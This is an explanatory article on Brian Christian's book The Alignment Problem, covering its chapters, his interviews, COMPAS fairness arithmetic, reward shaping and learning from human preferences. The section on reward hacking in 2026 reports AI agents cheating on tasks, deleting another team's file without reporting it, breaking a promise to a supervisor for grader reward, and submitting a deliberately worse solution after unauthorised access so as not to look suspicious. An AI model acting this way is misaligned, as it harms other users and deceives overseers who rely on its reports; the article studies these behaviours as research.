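# Brian Christian on The Alignment Problem: his book and his interviews about it

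## What is The Alignment Problem, and where has Brian Christian discussed it?

*The Alignment Problem: Machine Learning and Human Values* is a non-fiction book by the American writer Brian Christian, which W. W. Norton published on 6 October 2020. It is about what researchers call the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Christian credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with coining the term in 2014. In Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, he told Robert Wiblin that Russell had borrowed it from economics, where writers in the 1980s asked how to align the incentives of two parties to a contract.

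Christian holds degrees in computer science, philosophy and poetry, according to *Watch the Book Launch of The Alignment Problem* (2020), by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley. His earlier books were *The Most Human Human*, on conversation and the tests in which computers try to pass for people, and *Algorithms to Live By*, on decision-making, which he wrote with the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths. He spent four years on his third book, *The Alignment Problem*, and conducted about a hundred interviews with machine-learning researchers for it, he said in Polhemus (2020), *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning*.

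Christian committed himself to the project full-time in the summer and autumn of 2016, with two existing books in mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had warned of long-term risks to human existence from AI, and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* had warned of the harm that algorithms were already doing. Christian told Wiblin that he saw the two communities behind these books "really colliding". That same summer, ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, and the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned abstract worries into problems that machine-learning engineers could work on. He thought there was still a need for a book about the people responding to these warnings that would also teach readers some machine learning.

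Christian's thesis is that fairness research and technical AI safety are parts of one project. Fairness research studies bias, accountability and transparency in systems already in use. Technical AI safety research aims to keep AI systems, including far more capable future ones, from causing serious harm. Both try to get machine-learning systems to do what people want, whether the system is a six-parameter formula for parole recommendations or a language model with a hundred billion parameters.

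### Training, models and rewards

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to sweep a kitchen floor. The robot first has to tell a clean floor from a dirty one, and nobody can write rules that cover every crumb and shadow. So the engineer collects photographs, labels each one "clean" or "dirty", and feeds them one at a time into a program full of adjustable numbers. After each photograph, the computer compares the program's answer with the label and shifts all the numbers slightly to bring the answer closer to the label. This repeated correction is called training, and the resulting program is called a model. Its behaviour comes from data rather than from handwritten rules. If the training has gone well, the model also gives the right answer for floors that weren't in the photographs.

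Models today are usually neural networks. Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch devised the idea in the early 1940s as a simplified picture of the brain. In their version, each unit adds up its inputs and sends a signal only if the total passes a threshold; units in later versions send graded signals. The principle has changed much less than the scale. Christian estimated in the Wiblin interview that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, had about 60 million connections, and that the language model GPT-3 had 175 billion.

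Sweeping is harder to teach than looking, because no photograph comes with a label for the correct next stroke of the broom. Here the engineer can use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number assigned by a rule called the reward function, which might give ten points for a clean floor. Each stroke changes the floor that the robot faces next, so its mistakes carry forward. The points may also arrive only after hundreds of strokes, so the robot has to work out which strokes helped earn them.

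One remedy is temporal difference learning, which means learning from changes in one's own forecast. If the robot expects eight points, knocks over the bin, and now expects five, it can learn from the drop of three that something went wrong, without waiting for the end of the job. Any points it receives in the meantime also count, so the error is the reward just received, plus the new forecast, minus the old one. Christian illustrates this with a weather forecast. Someone who says on Monday that the chance of rain on Friday is 80%, then on Tuesday lowers it to 60%, can learn from the difference before Friday comes.

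Something like the kitchen example really happened to Griffiths. He praised his young daughter for sweeping rubbish into the bin with a toy brush, and she promptly tipped it back onto the floor so she could sweep it up and be praised again. In Christian's reading, Griffiths had rewarded the act of sweeping when he wanted a clean floor.

### The three parts of the book

Christian arranged the book in three parts of three chapters each. The first part, *Prophecy*, covers systems that predict, with chapters on representation, fairness and transparency. The representation chapter is about what a model learns, or fails to learn, from its data. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, and three years later the company was still suppressing the label. Models trained on ordinary English text associate doctors with men and nurses with women. The fairness chapter runs from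 a 1927 attempt in Illinois to predict which prisoners would violate parole to the dispute over COMPAS. Grabb (2024), in *The Alignment Problem*, highlights the Illinois attempt for readers in forensic psychiatry.

The book's best argument for being able to look inside a model is in the chapter on transparency, in a passage that the Alignment Newsletter's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) reproduces at length. Rich Caruana had trained a neural network to judge the risk to pneumonia patients, while a colleague used the same data to build a second model made of readable rules. According to one rule, patients with asthma were at low risk and could go home. Doctors recognised the pattern as real. Hospitals consider asthma so dangerous in pneumonia patients that they admit them at once, probably to intensive care, and fewer of them died because of that care. A hospital that followed the rule would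 have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their death rate. Caruana realised that his neural network must have learned the same pattern in a form nobody could read. Some twenty years later, with better tools, he found that the data also made chest pain, heart disease and being over 100 look protective.

*Agency* is about systems that act, with chapters on reinforcement, shaping and curiosity, and Christian draws as heavily on psychology here as on computing. Shaping means rewarding steps towards a desired behaviour. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner wanted to teach a pigeon to bowl and planned to feed it when it first swiped at the ball, but it didn't. He and his colleagues then rewarded anything that faintly resembled a swipe, at first perhaps just a glance at the ball, and within minutes the bird was knocking the ball about.

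Ideas have also travelled from AI to neuroscience. Neuroscientists had found that the brain cells that release dopamine fired when a monkey found fruit unexpectedly, but stopped firing once the fruit was routine, though the monkey still wanted it. Neither reward nor surprise alone explained the recordings. Peter Dayan, who had worked on the mathematics of reinforcement learning, and his colleagues recognised the pattern as temporal difference learning. Christian told Wiblin that this is still the accepted account, though it has many complicated details. He takes it as a sign that AI researchers are discovering learning mechanisms that had already evolved.

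Christian's main example of curiosity is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In 2015 the AI company DeepMind announced a single program that could learn about 60 Atari games, most of them to a superhuman standard, but it scored zero on this one. The player must climb, jump, swing and dodge through a long sequence before earning any points, and a program pressing buttons at random never gets that far. DeepMind researchers then drew on a finding that infants prefer to look at things they haven't seen before, and gave the program a bonus for unfamiliar images. With that bonus it could play most of the game.

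The last part, *Normativity*, covers how a machine might learn what people want when they cannot spell it out. Its chapters discuss imitation (copying what someone does, as a learner driver might), inference (working out someone's goal from their behaviour) and uncertainty (what a system should do when it is unsure of the goal). The Alignment Newsletter says this part addresses the alignment problem directly, while the first two are organised partly around how researchers made AI systems capable at all. That seems fair. A reader who wants only the material on future AI could start at chapter seven, but would miss the connection Christian most wants to make.

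### The interview record

An interview with Lucas Perry on the Future of Life Institute's AI Alignment Podcast is sometimes listed among Christian's interviews, but the institute's own lists contain no such episode. The last entry under the institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* is a conversation with Andrew Critch dated 16 September 2020, three weeks before Christian's book came out. Listings of the institute's podcast from late 2019 to April 2023, including its *Podcasts* archive for 2021 and 2022, show no episode with Christian either. A recording may still exist, since lists can have gaps, but until one is found there is no basis for quoting Christian from it. Perry's series did cover a central topic of the book, inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring the reward function that someone's behaviour appears to maximise. The institute lists episodes on the subject with Dylan Hadfield-Menell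 in April 2018 and January 2019, and with Rohin Shah in December 2018. Views from those episodes should be attributed to those two researchers, not to Christian.

The fullest interview is the one for the 80,000 Hours podcast, published on 5 March 2021. It runs nearly three hours and has a complete transcript with links to the research discussed. It is the best source for why Christian wrote the book and for his personal opinions. In it, he also rethinks the field's assumptions soon after the book's publication. He told Wiblin that many theoretical papers describe one human who builds one robot, whereas users of GPT-3 rent access to a system that its maker, OpenAI, can cut off and that they cannot retrain at will. Wiblin did not have time to cover the whole book and started about a third of the way in, at *Agency*, so they say little about the chapters on bias, fairness and transparency.

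Many Minds' *Aligning AI with our values* (2021) fills much of that gap. It is an 83-minute conversation from 17 February 2021, with a transcript, and its notes list the Google photo incident, COMPAS and the crash in Tempe in which a driverless car struck a pedestrian. Brain Inspired, a podcast on neuroscience and AI, released *BI 098 Brian Christian* (2021) a day later. Its timestamps mark discussions of whether people know their own values, inverse reinforcement learning, and how worried the experts are. Towards Data Science's *Brian Christian*, episode 85 of a podcast for data scientists, is the one to try for the link between bias in present systems and existential risk.

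Ezra Klein's interview for the New York Times, released on 4 June 2021, is more political. Its topics include the use of machine learning by governments and corporations, the regulation of algorithms, and how AI reflects inequality, according to CHAI's *Brian Christian on The Ezra Klein Show*. The newspaper published a transcript, and Pam (2021) reposted an excerpt from it in *Transcript*.

The earliest of these conversations took place at the launch CHAI held on 21 October 2020. The Canadian broadcaster Nora Young interviewed Christian, and the audience asked questions; a recording is online. CHAI was hardly a neutral host, since Christian is an affiliate of the centre, Russell directed it and introduced the event, and CHAI's *Brian Christian Publishes The Alignment Problem* (2020) lists sixteen researchers whose work appears in the book.

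### Reception

Reviewers liked *The Alignment Problem* (2020). It won a science communication award from the US National Academies, and in 2024 the New York Times put it first among its five best books on AI. Klein called it the best book he had read on the key technical and moral questions of AI. Christian's page for the book includes praise from O'Neil and Russell, who come from opposite sides of the divide he set out to bridge, though endorsements on an author's website are weak evidence of quality.

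Substantial criticism is harder to find. The closest is Bayesian Investor's *The Alignment Problem* (2021), a favourable blog review with a section on the book's weak parts. The blogger doubts Christian's emphasis on training systems on easy material before harder material, and suspects that this mostly helps weak systems and will matter little once developers use more computing power. The blogger also objects to a proposed regulation that would let people see and change any model of their preferences, so that a recovering alcoholic, for example, could switch off advertisements for drink. The blogger argues that Facebook would have to simplify its system to comply, which would make its advertisements worse. This is a guess about one company, from a shopper who finds the advertisements useful. The third complaint is stronger. Christian reports that some researchers fear the end of the world,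 but it is hard to tell whether he agrees. He was a little more forthcoming with Wiblin five months after publication, when he described himself as "more hopeful than not" and accepted Wiblin's description of the situation as "touch and go".

Other reviewers noticed omissions. Ben Wolfson, in *New Event*, a newsletter from the technology community Reboot, asked whether aligning machines with human values might spread one group's values at the expense of everyone else's, since Christian himself admits that human values do not line up neatly. The military lawyer Benjamin Zeskind, in the Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem* (2025), recommended the book to his colleagues and read it as a warning to those rushing to field autonomous weapons, though Christian's only discussion of them is a brief mention of "killer robots". On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research,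 the reviewer in *Book Review* searched the chapters for errors, gave up, and could imagine only one fault, that a book so dependent on current research might be obsolete in a decade or two. Wiblin's March 2021 interview already had a segment on developments since Christian finished writing.

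## Why can a risk score not be fair in every sense at once?

COMPAS, the risk score in the book's chapter on fairness, is a commercial product of Equivant, a company formerly called Northpointe. In Broward County, Florida, most people arriving in jail answered a questionnaire, and the software turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10, including one for their risk of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The county used the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial.

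The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them with criminal records up to 1 April 2016. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years and treats any medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. In the table, "flagged" means having a medium or high score. The figures come from a sample of 7,214 people, most of them Black or white.

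| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate (share flagged among those who did not reoffend) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share not flagged among those who did reoffend) | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. White defendants who did reoffend were far more likely than Black reoffenders to have been rated low risk. Even after adjusting for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and gender, ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

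Northpointe pointed to the last row, which shows that flagged Black and white defendants reoffended at roughly the same rate. The rate was slightly higher for Black defendants, so the small difference ran in the opposite direction from the alleged bias. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, three criminal justice researchers, also defended the score in a rejoinder. They argued that the right test is calibration, meaning that each score corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in every group, and showed that COMPAS passed it for race.

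The score was less consistent across genders. Among people rated high risk, 61.2% of men reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women, according to ProPublica. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. A judge who read a woman's score the same way as a man's would have overestimated her risk.

The base rates in the table are probably too high. People assessed after 1 April 2014 could not be followed for two full years before the records ended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica dropped these people if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had, which left too many reoffenders in the data. This also inflates the share of flagged people who reoffended, but it cannot change the false positive rate, which counts only people who did not reoffend.

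### The arithmetic behind the dispute

ProPublica and Northpointe had both described the same score accurately. Two mathematical papers, written independently at about the same time, showed why a score that passes Northpointe's test will normally fail ProPublica's.

The simpler result is an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to analyse the Broward data:

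FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the group's base rate, and FPR is the false positive rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags, or one minus the false negative rate. The identity follows from counting. Flagged reoffenders make up p × TPR of the group, and for each of them there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged people. Multiplying the two gives the false positives as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1−p gives them as a share of the people who did not reoffend, which is the FPR.

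Suppose 50% of the people in one group of 1,000 reoffend, and 20% in another group of the same size. Suppose also that the score works equally well in both groups, in that 70% of the people it flags reoffend and it flags 70% of the people who reoffend.

- The first group has 500 reoffenders, and the score flags 350 of them. Since these are 70% of everyone flagged, the score must flag 500 people in all, and 150 of them do not reoffend. That is 150 out of 500 harmless people, or 30%.
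- The second group has 200 reoffenders, and the score flags 140 of them. It flags 200 people in all, and 60 of them do not reoffend. That is 60 out of 800 harmless people, or 7.5%.

A harmless person in the first group is therefore four times as likely to be flagged, although nobody has tampered with the score. The formula gives the same ratio. Its last two factors are identical for both groups, so the false positive rates differ only because p/(1−p) is 1 in the first group and 0.25 in the second.

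An engineer could close the gap in false positive rates only by making the score worse in another way. Lowering the first group's rate to 7.5% while keeping its flags 70% reliable would mean catching only 17.5% of its reoffenders. Raising the second group's rate to 30% by flagging more harmless people would leave 140 reoffenders among 380 flagged people. A flag would then mean a 37% risk in the second group and a 70% risk in the first. The real figures are similar. Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%, to match the white false positive rate while keeping flags as reliable as they were for white defendants.

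Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version that needs no cut-off between low and high risk. They set three conditions for scores that state a probability:

1. The score is calibrated within each group, so that among people given a 30% risk, 30% reoffend.
2. People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
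3. People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

If a score is calibrated, the average score in a group must equal the group's base rate, p. Let x be the average score of the people who don't reoffend, and y that of the people who do. Then (1−p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x/(1−y) = p/(1−p). If x and y are the same in both groups, p/(1−p) must be too, so the groups must have the same base rate. The only exception is a score that gives 0 to everyone who will not reoffend and 1 to everyone who will, because the first equation then holds for any p.

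The conflict disappears if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, but neither case is much use to a court. COMPAS is far from perfect. In ProPublica's data, it ranked a random pair of defendants correctly only about 64% of the time. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. Giving everyone the same score would then meet them, but it wouldn't help a judge tell defendants apart.

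The proof applies to any method of producing risk scores. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a judge who estimated risks by intuition would face the same constraint. Abolishing the software would therefore leave the conflict in place and make it harder to measure.

### How much do the theorems settle?

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come very close to meeting all three conditions only where base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their result does not rule out a tolerable compromise that departs further from exact equality. Chouldechova found that letting the reliability of a flag differ by even five percentage points between groups allows a wide range of error rates. She thinks this may be the best course in some cases, and notes that a court could do it by setting different cut-offs for different groups.

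The disagreement over this trade-off is real but narrower than the word "impossible" suggests. We can estimate the trade-off by putting ProPublica's figures into the identity. If Black defendants had the same two error rates as white defendants, a flag would mean about a 70% chance of reoffending for a Black defendant and 59% for a white one. Some people would accept that 11-point difference in return for equal error rates. Others would object that a Black and a white defendant with the same score could then be treated differently because of their race.

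A deeper objection is that ProPublica counted arrests, while courts care about offending, as Chouldechova herself warns. According to the FBI figures she cites, American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many of the people counted as not reoffending may have reoffended without being caught. Suppose 400 people out of 1,000 reoffend in each of two groups, but police arrest 300 of them in one group and 200 in the other. The data will show base rates of 30% and 20%. A score calibrated to those data will rate the more heavily policed group as more dangerous, although the two groups reoffend at the same rate. Unequal policing could also hide a real difference. Researchers can't tell from the arrest records alone which has happened, and a score can pass every test in the table while predicting police activity as much as crime.

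Detention creates another gap in the evidence, because a person in jail has little chance to show that release would have been safe. On the University of Nebraska podcast Tech Refactored in 2022, Christian said that differences in judges' strictness make justice partly a matter of luck but also produce evidence. If a lenient judge releases the kind of defendant a strict judge detains, researchers can see what those defendants go on to do. Applying one algorithm to everybody would remove that comparison, and a mistake could go unnoticed for years. He called this a decision-making "monoculture", by analogy with a crop that a single disease can wipe out.

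As an alternative, he tentatively suggested giving each judge a personal model that weighs public safety against, say, a family's loss of income as that judge does, but more consistently. This would keep the variety among judges while removing the effects of hunger and fatigue. But it would also apply a prejudiced judge's prejudices more consistently, which is a serious drawback when the complaint is about race.

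Kleinberg and colleagues decline to say which measure a court should choose, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Much depends on what happens to the people the score flags as high-risk. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives low-risk defendants the minimum penalty and high-risk defendants the maximum. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups is the gap between maximum and minimum multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag added twelve months to a sentence, the Broward error rates would give Black defendants who will not reoffend about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who will not reoffend. If a flag brought drug treatment or help finding work, the same error rates would give those Black defendants more help. American federal courts use another risk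 score largely to direct help of this kind.

The choice of threshold also affects victims of crime. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as wrongly flagging a harmless person. Someone who accepts the top of that range will want a low threshold, which will cause many false alarms, mostly in the group with the higher base rate. Whether that is acceptable cannot be proved mathematically. Chouldechova concludes that courts should keep using data, since statistical instruments tend to be more accurate than professional judgement, but should test the instruments for harm in each particular use.

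The unequal error rates ProPublica found are therefore weak evidence that Northpointe built a prejudiced score, because any equally reliable score would have produced some such gap in Broward County. They are much better evidence of who would suffer from the score's mistakes if judges used it to keep people in jail, and that surely matters more to a defendant awaiting trial.

### Bias that a model inherits from its data

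The measures of fairness would conflict even if the records were perfect. Another kind of bias comes from the records, and word embeddings are one of Christian's clearest examples. A word embedding gives each word a position in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so that words people use in similar ways are close together.

A two-dimensional example shows the principle. The first number stands for gender and the second for royalty, with "man" at (1, 0), "woman" at (−1, 0), "king" at (1, 1) and "queen" at (−1, 1). Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives (−1, 1), which is "queen". In a real embedding, the numbers come from patterns in a huge quantity of text, and nobody labels the dimensions. The result lands near "queen" rather than exactly on it.

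Christian explained on Tech Refactored that the same sum starting from "doctor" gives a result near "nurse". The training procedure cannot distinguish between "king", whose meaning includes gender, and "doctor", whose meaning does not, so it reproduces both gender patterns found in the text.

This matters when a company uses such a model to choose people. Christian's example is a system of roughly this kind that Amazon built and tested for sorting job applications. It favoured CVs whose language resembled that of engineers the company had already hired, most of whom were men. The first version marked applicants down for the word "women's", as in a women's college or a women's hockey team. Engineers tried to remove the bias, but the model also picked up on sports that more men play, and on verbs such as "executed" and "captured" that were more typical of male applicants. The team eventually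 scrapped the system. Deleting the gender box from the application form would not have helped, because so much else in a CV indicates gender.

The podcast's host asked whether it was fair to blame the algorithm for revealing human prejudice. Christian agreed that the bias generally reflects the society that produced the data, and described how researchers use embeddings to study it. The gender associations of job titles closely track official statistics on who does those jobs, and a team that built an embedding for each decade of the twentieth century could trace how stereotypes of Asian Americans changed. He worries about using models to make decisions because machine learning "assumes that the future will be like the past", whereas each generation tends to find its parents' morals archaic. He cited the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's comparison with banks that still run on decades-old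 programming languages. A hiring model trained on this decade's recruits could keep repeating this decade's hiring habits long after people had abandoned them.

That answer is better than just calling the model biased. An embedding that links steelworkers with men may accurately reflect the workforce, as a social scientist would want. But an employer who ranks applicants by that association makes it harder for the workforce to change.

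The language models available to employers today also learn from text that people wrote, so they can absorb the same associations. One way to check is to give a model the same CV under different names and compare how often it recommends an interview. This catches a model whose recommendations change with the name, but would miss one whose recommendations change with the hockey team. Comparing error rates, as ProPublica did, is harder in hiring than in the courts, because an employer seldom finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job. It therefore cannot tell how many good applicants were screened out by the model, or from which groups.

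## Why is a goal hard to write down, and can a machine infer it from people?

One of Christian's favourite examples of a badly written reward involves a program that had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target. As in *Montezuma's Revenge*, random attempts would almost never reach the goal, so the researchers added points for progress. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that the researchers came back after a long weekend to find the bicycle going in circles as fast as it could, earning points on the half of each lap that led towards the target.

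The story is accurate. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe the experiment in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They rewarded the program for driving the bicycle towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation in a lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

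A large reward for reaching the goal would not necessarily have helped. In Klassen's simplified version, the program loses one point for every step, gains three for every step towards the goal, and gains 100 for reaching it. A step forward followed by a step back therefore gains it one point. After 100 such pairs it has earned as many points as the goal is worth, and it can keep earning more indefinitely.

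Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the repair. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising that state is. When the program moves from s to a new state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor, γ, is how much a point received one step later is worth relative to a point received now. If γ is 1, delay doesn't reduce a point's value.

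If γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the target in metres, a bicycle 100 metres away has a potential of −100. Riding 10 metres closer raises this to −90 and earns 10 points. Riding back loses those 10 points, so the loop earns nothing. Under the faulty rule, each loop earned 10 points, so a thousand loops would have earned 10,000 without bringing the bicycle any closer.

The same cancellation happens on any route. The program gains each intermediate potential on entering a state and loses it on leaving, so the total bonus is the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. All routes from the same start to the target earn the same bonus, so the bonus cannot make a bad route look better than a good one. The γ in the formula makes the sums cancel when later points are worth less. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a bonus never changes which behaviour is best,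 and that any other kind of bonus can change it in some environments.

Christian summarises the lesson as a rule that designers should reward states of the world, not actions. The rule is good but slightly loose, because a bicycle rewarded every second for being near the target could park a metre away and collect points indefinitely. The formula instead rewards the change in position and subtracts points when the bicycle undoes it. Griffiths's daughter could also have exploited praise for a clean floor by dirtying it and cleaning it again, unless tipping out the rubbish made her lose as much praise as she had earned by sweeping it up.

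The theorem does not help if the original goal is wrong. Christian gives the example of a basketball-playing machine that gets its reward from the scoreboard. A fairly clever machine would learn to play basketball, but a far cleverer one would learn to rewire the scoreboard, and even a perfectly designed bonus would only help it do that sooner.

A goal can also work well until the learner gets good at pursuing it. In the early 1990s, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that inherited their reward functions from their parents, with random mutations. Creatures that liked trees did well because trees hid them from predators. But the creatures learned during their lives. By old age, some had become so good at staying near trees that they never left to eat, and they starved. Ackley called this "tree senility". The inherited liking for trees persisted because these creatures had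 reproduced before they starved.

### Reward hacking in 2026

AI agents still exploit badly written rewards. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker's 25 scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

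OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan recorded 8.0% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, so rates can differ greatly even within one company. Frequent cheating is evidently not inevitable in capable agents. But the low figures are averages over chosen scenarios, so they don't show how often the models cheat in everyday work.

How often AI agents cheat depends heavily on their circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

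Such experiments count how often a model cheats but don't show what it has learned to pursue. A model that pursues good work and a model that pursues high marks behave identically as long as good work gets high marks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents that gave them opposite beliefs about what the grader, the automatic process that scores their work, rewards. If the copies then behave differently, their beliefs about the grader must be the cause.

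In one test, a model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do what it believes its grader rewards, although the strength of the trend varied between tasks and these versions are not the o3 that the public used.

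The result also makes low cheating scores harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised such a test and sided with the user because they expected the graders to reward it. They also cite a case from Anthropic's records in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

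### Inferring the goal from behaviour

Christian told Wiblin that Russell and others increasingly argue against writing rewards by hand at all, because nobody can foresee every loophole. The simplest alternative is imitation. In the early 1990s Dean Pomerleau, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small neural network to steer a military vehicle using examples of how he turned the wheel. The network steered for two hours on the highway between Pittsburgh and Lake Erie, though it did not control the accelerator or the brakes.

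Imitation becomes unreliable after a mistake. If a car trained this way drifts slightly, its view of the road no longer matches anything in a competent driver's demonstrations, so it is likely to make a worse mistake next. One remedy is to switch control at random between the learner and a human, who then demonstrates how to recover. But a learner that only copies still doesn't learn the purpose of the driving.

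Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer a goal from behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally defined the problem as taking a description of an environment and a record of how someone behaves in it, and finding a reward function for which that behaviour is the best possible. The approach is attractive because, in Christian's words, "often our goals are simpler than our actions". For example, saying that a driver wants to avoid crashes, make progress and keep to the right lane is much shorter than listing what to do in every arrangement of traffic.

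Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and by the bicycle theorem, so does adding any bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Some of this ambiguity matters in practice. Suppose a woman always drives to work by the coast road, which is both the fastest route and the prettiest. A machine watching her cannot tell whether she cares about speed or scenery until roadworks make the coast road slow.

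Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring small, simple rewards that make the observed choices clearly better than the alternatives. In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Ng avoided part of the problem by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as the number of collisions and the share of time spent in the right lane. Suppose a driver has no collisions and spends 80% of the time in the right lane. A program that matches both figures earns the same total reward as the driver, whatever the weights are, so it can perform as well as the driver without discovering the true weights.

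They tested this in a simple highway simulator, where a person demonstrated several driving styles for about two minutes each. The program learned the styles, including one in which the demonstrator deliberately hit other cars. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person is trying to do without evaluating whether they should do it.

A machine using this method can also outperform the person it learns from. Christian's example is a model helicopter at Stanford that learned stunts from a human pilot's imperfect attempts. The system inferred the stunt the pilot intended and flew it better than the pilot could.

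### Learning from comparisons

Almost anyone can recognise a backflip, but few people could describe one in terms of forces on joints, and nobody can demonstrate one for a simulated robot with an unfamiliar body. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used this ability to recognise a backflip to train such a robot in 2017. The robot began by wriggling at random. A person watched two short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, and the computer used these choices to train a reward model, which scores behaviour as a person would. The robot then practised to raise its score and produced new clips to compare. After about 900 comparisons, which took about an hour, the robot could do a backflip and land on its feet.

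To learn from a choice, the computer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. If the reward model gives clip A a total score of rA and clip B a score of rB, the rule is:

probability that the person prefers A = 1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB))

If two clips have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores has no effect. If the person chooses a clip that the model gave only a 27% chance, training raises that clip's score and lowers the other's.

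Christian called the result "very, very encouraging", partly because the researchers had not expected it to work. But he doubted that the method would scale easily to questions such as which of two imaginary front pages from 2030 shows a happier world. Even in the original project, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera instead, because the person judging it had rewarded what looked like a grasp on the screen.

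In the 2021 interview Christian described summarising text as the current frontier for this approach, because nobody can write a formula for a good summary. OpenAI soon extended the approach to general instructions, first in InstructGPT and then in ChatGPT. People wrote example answers for a language model to imitate, then ranked several of its answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, using the same rule as for the backflips, and used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to earn higher scores. It also penalised the language model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, since a model trained hard enough to maximise a reward model's scores will find answers that score well but that people dislike.

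Reward models, which Christian has since studied, made it practical to train a chatbot to be helpful without anyone defining helpfulness. But a reward model can still learn the wrong goal, because it learns from raters' choices. A rater who cannot check a medical answer may choose the more confident one, and the reward model will then score confidence as though it were accuracy.

### When people do not do what they want

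All these methods infer people's wishes from their choices. This can go wrong, as in Christian's example of a man with an alcohol addiction. A system that watches him will infer that he wants alcohol and help him get it. Christian told Wiblin about a real case, in which someone he knows realised that an app had detected them staring at pictures of drink. Apps record how many milliseconds an image stays on the screen, so a user can reveal a weakness without clicking on anything.

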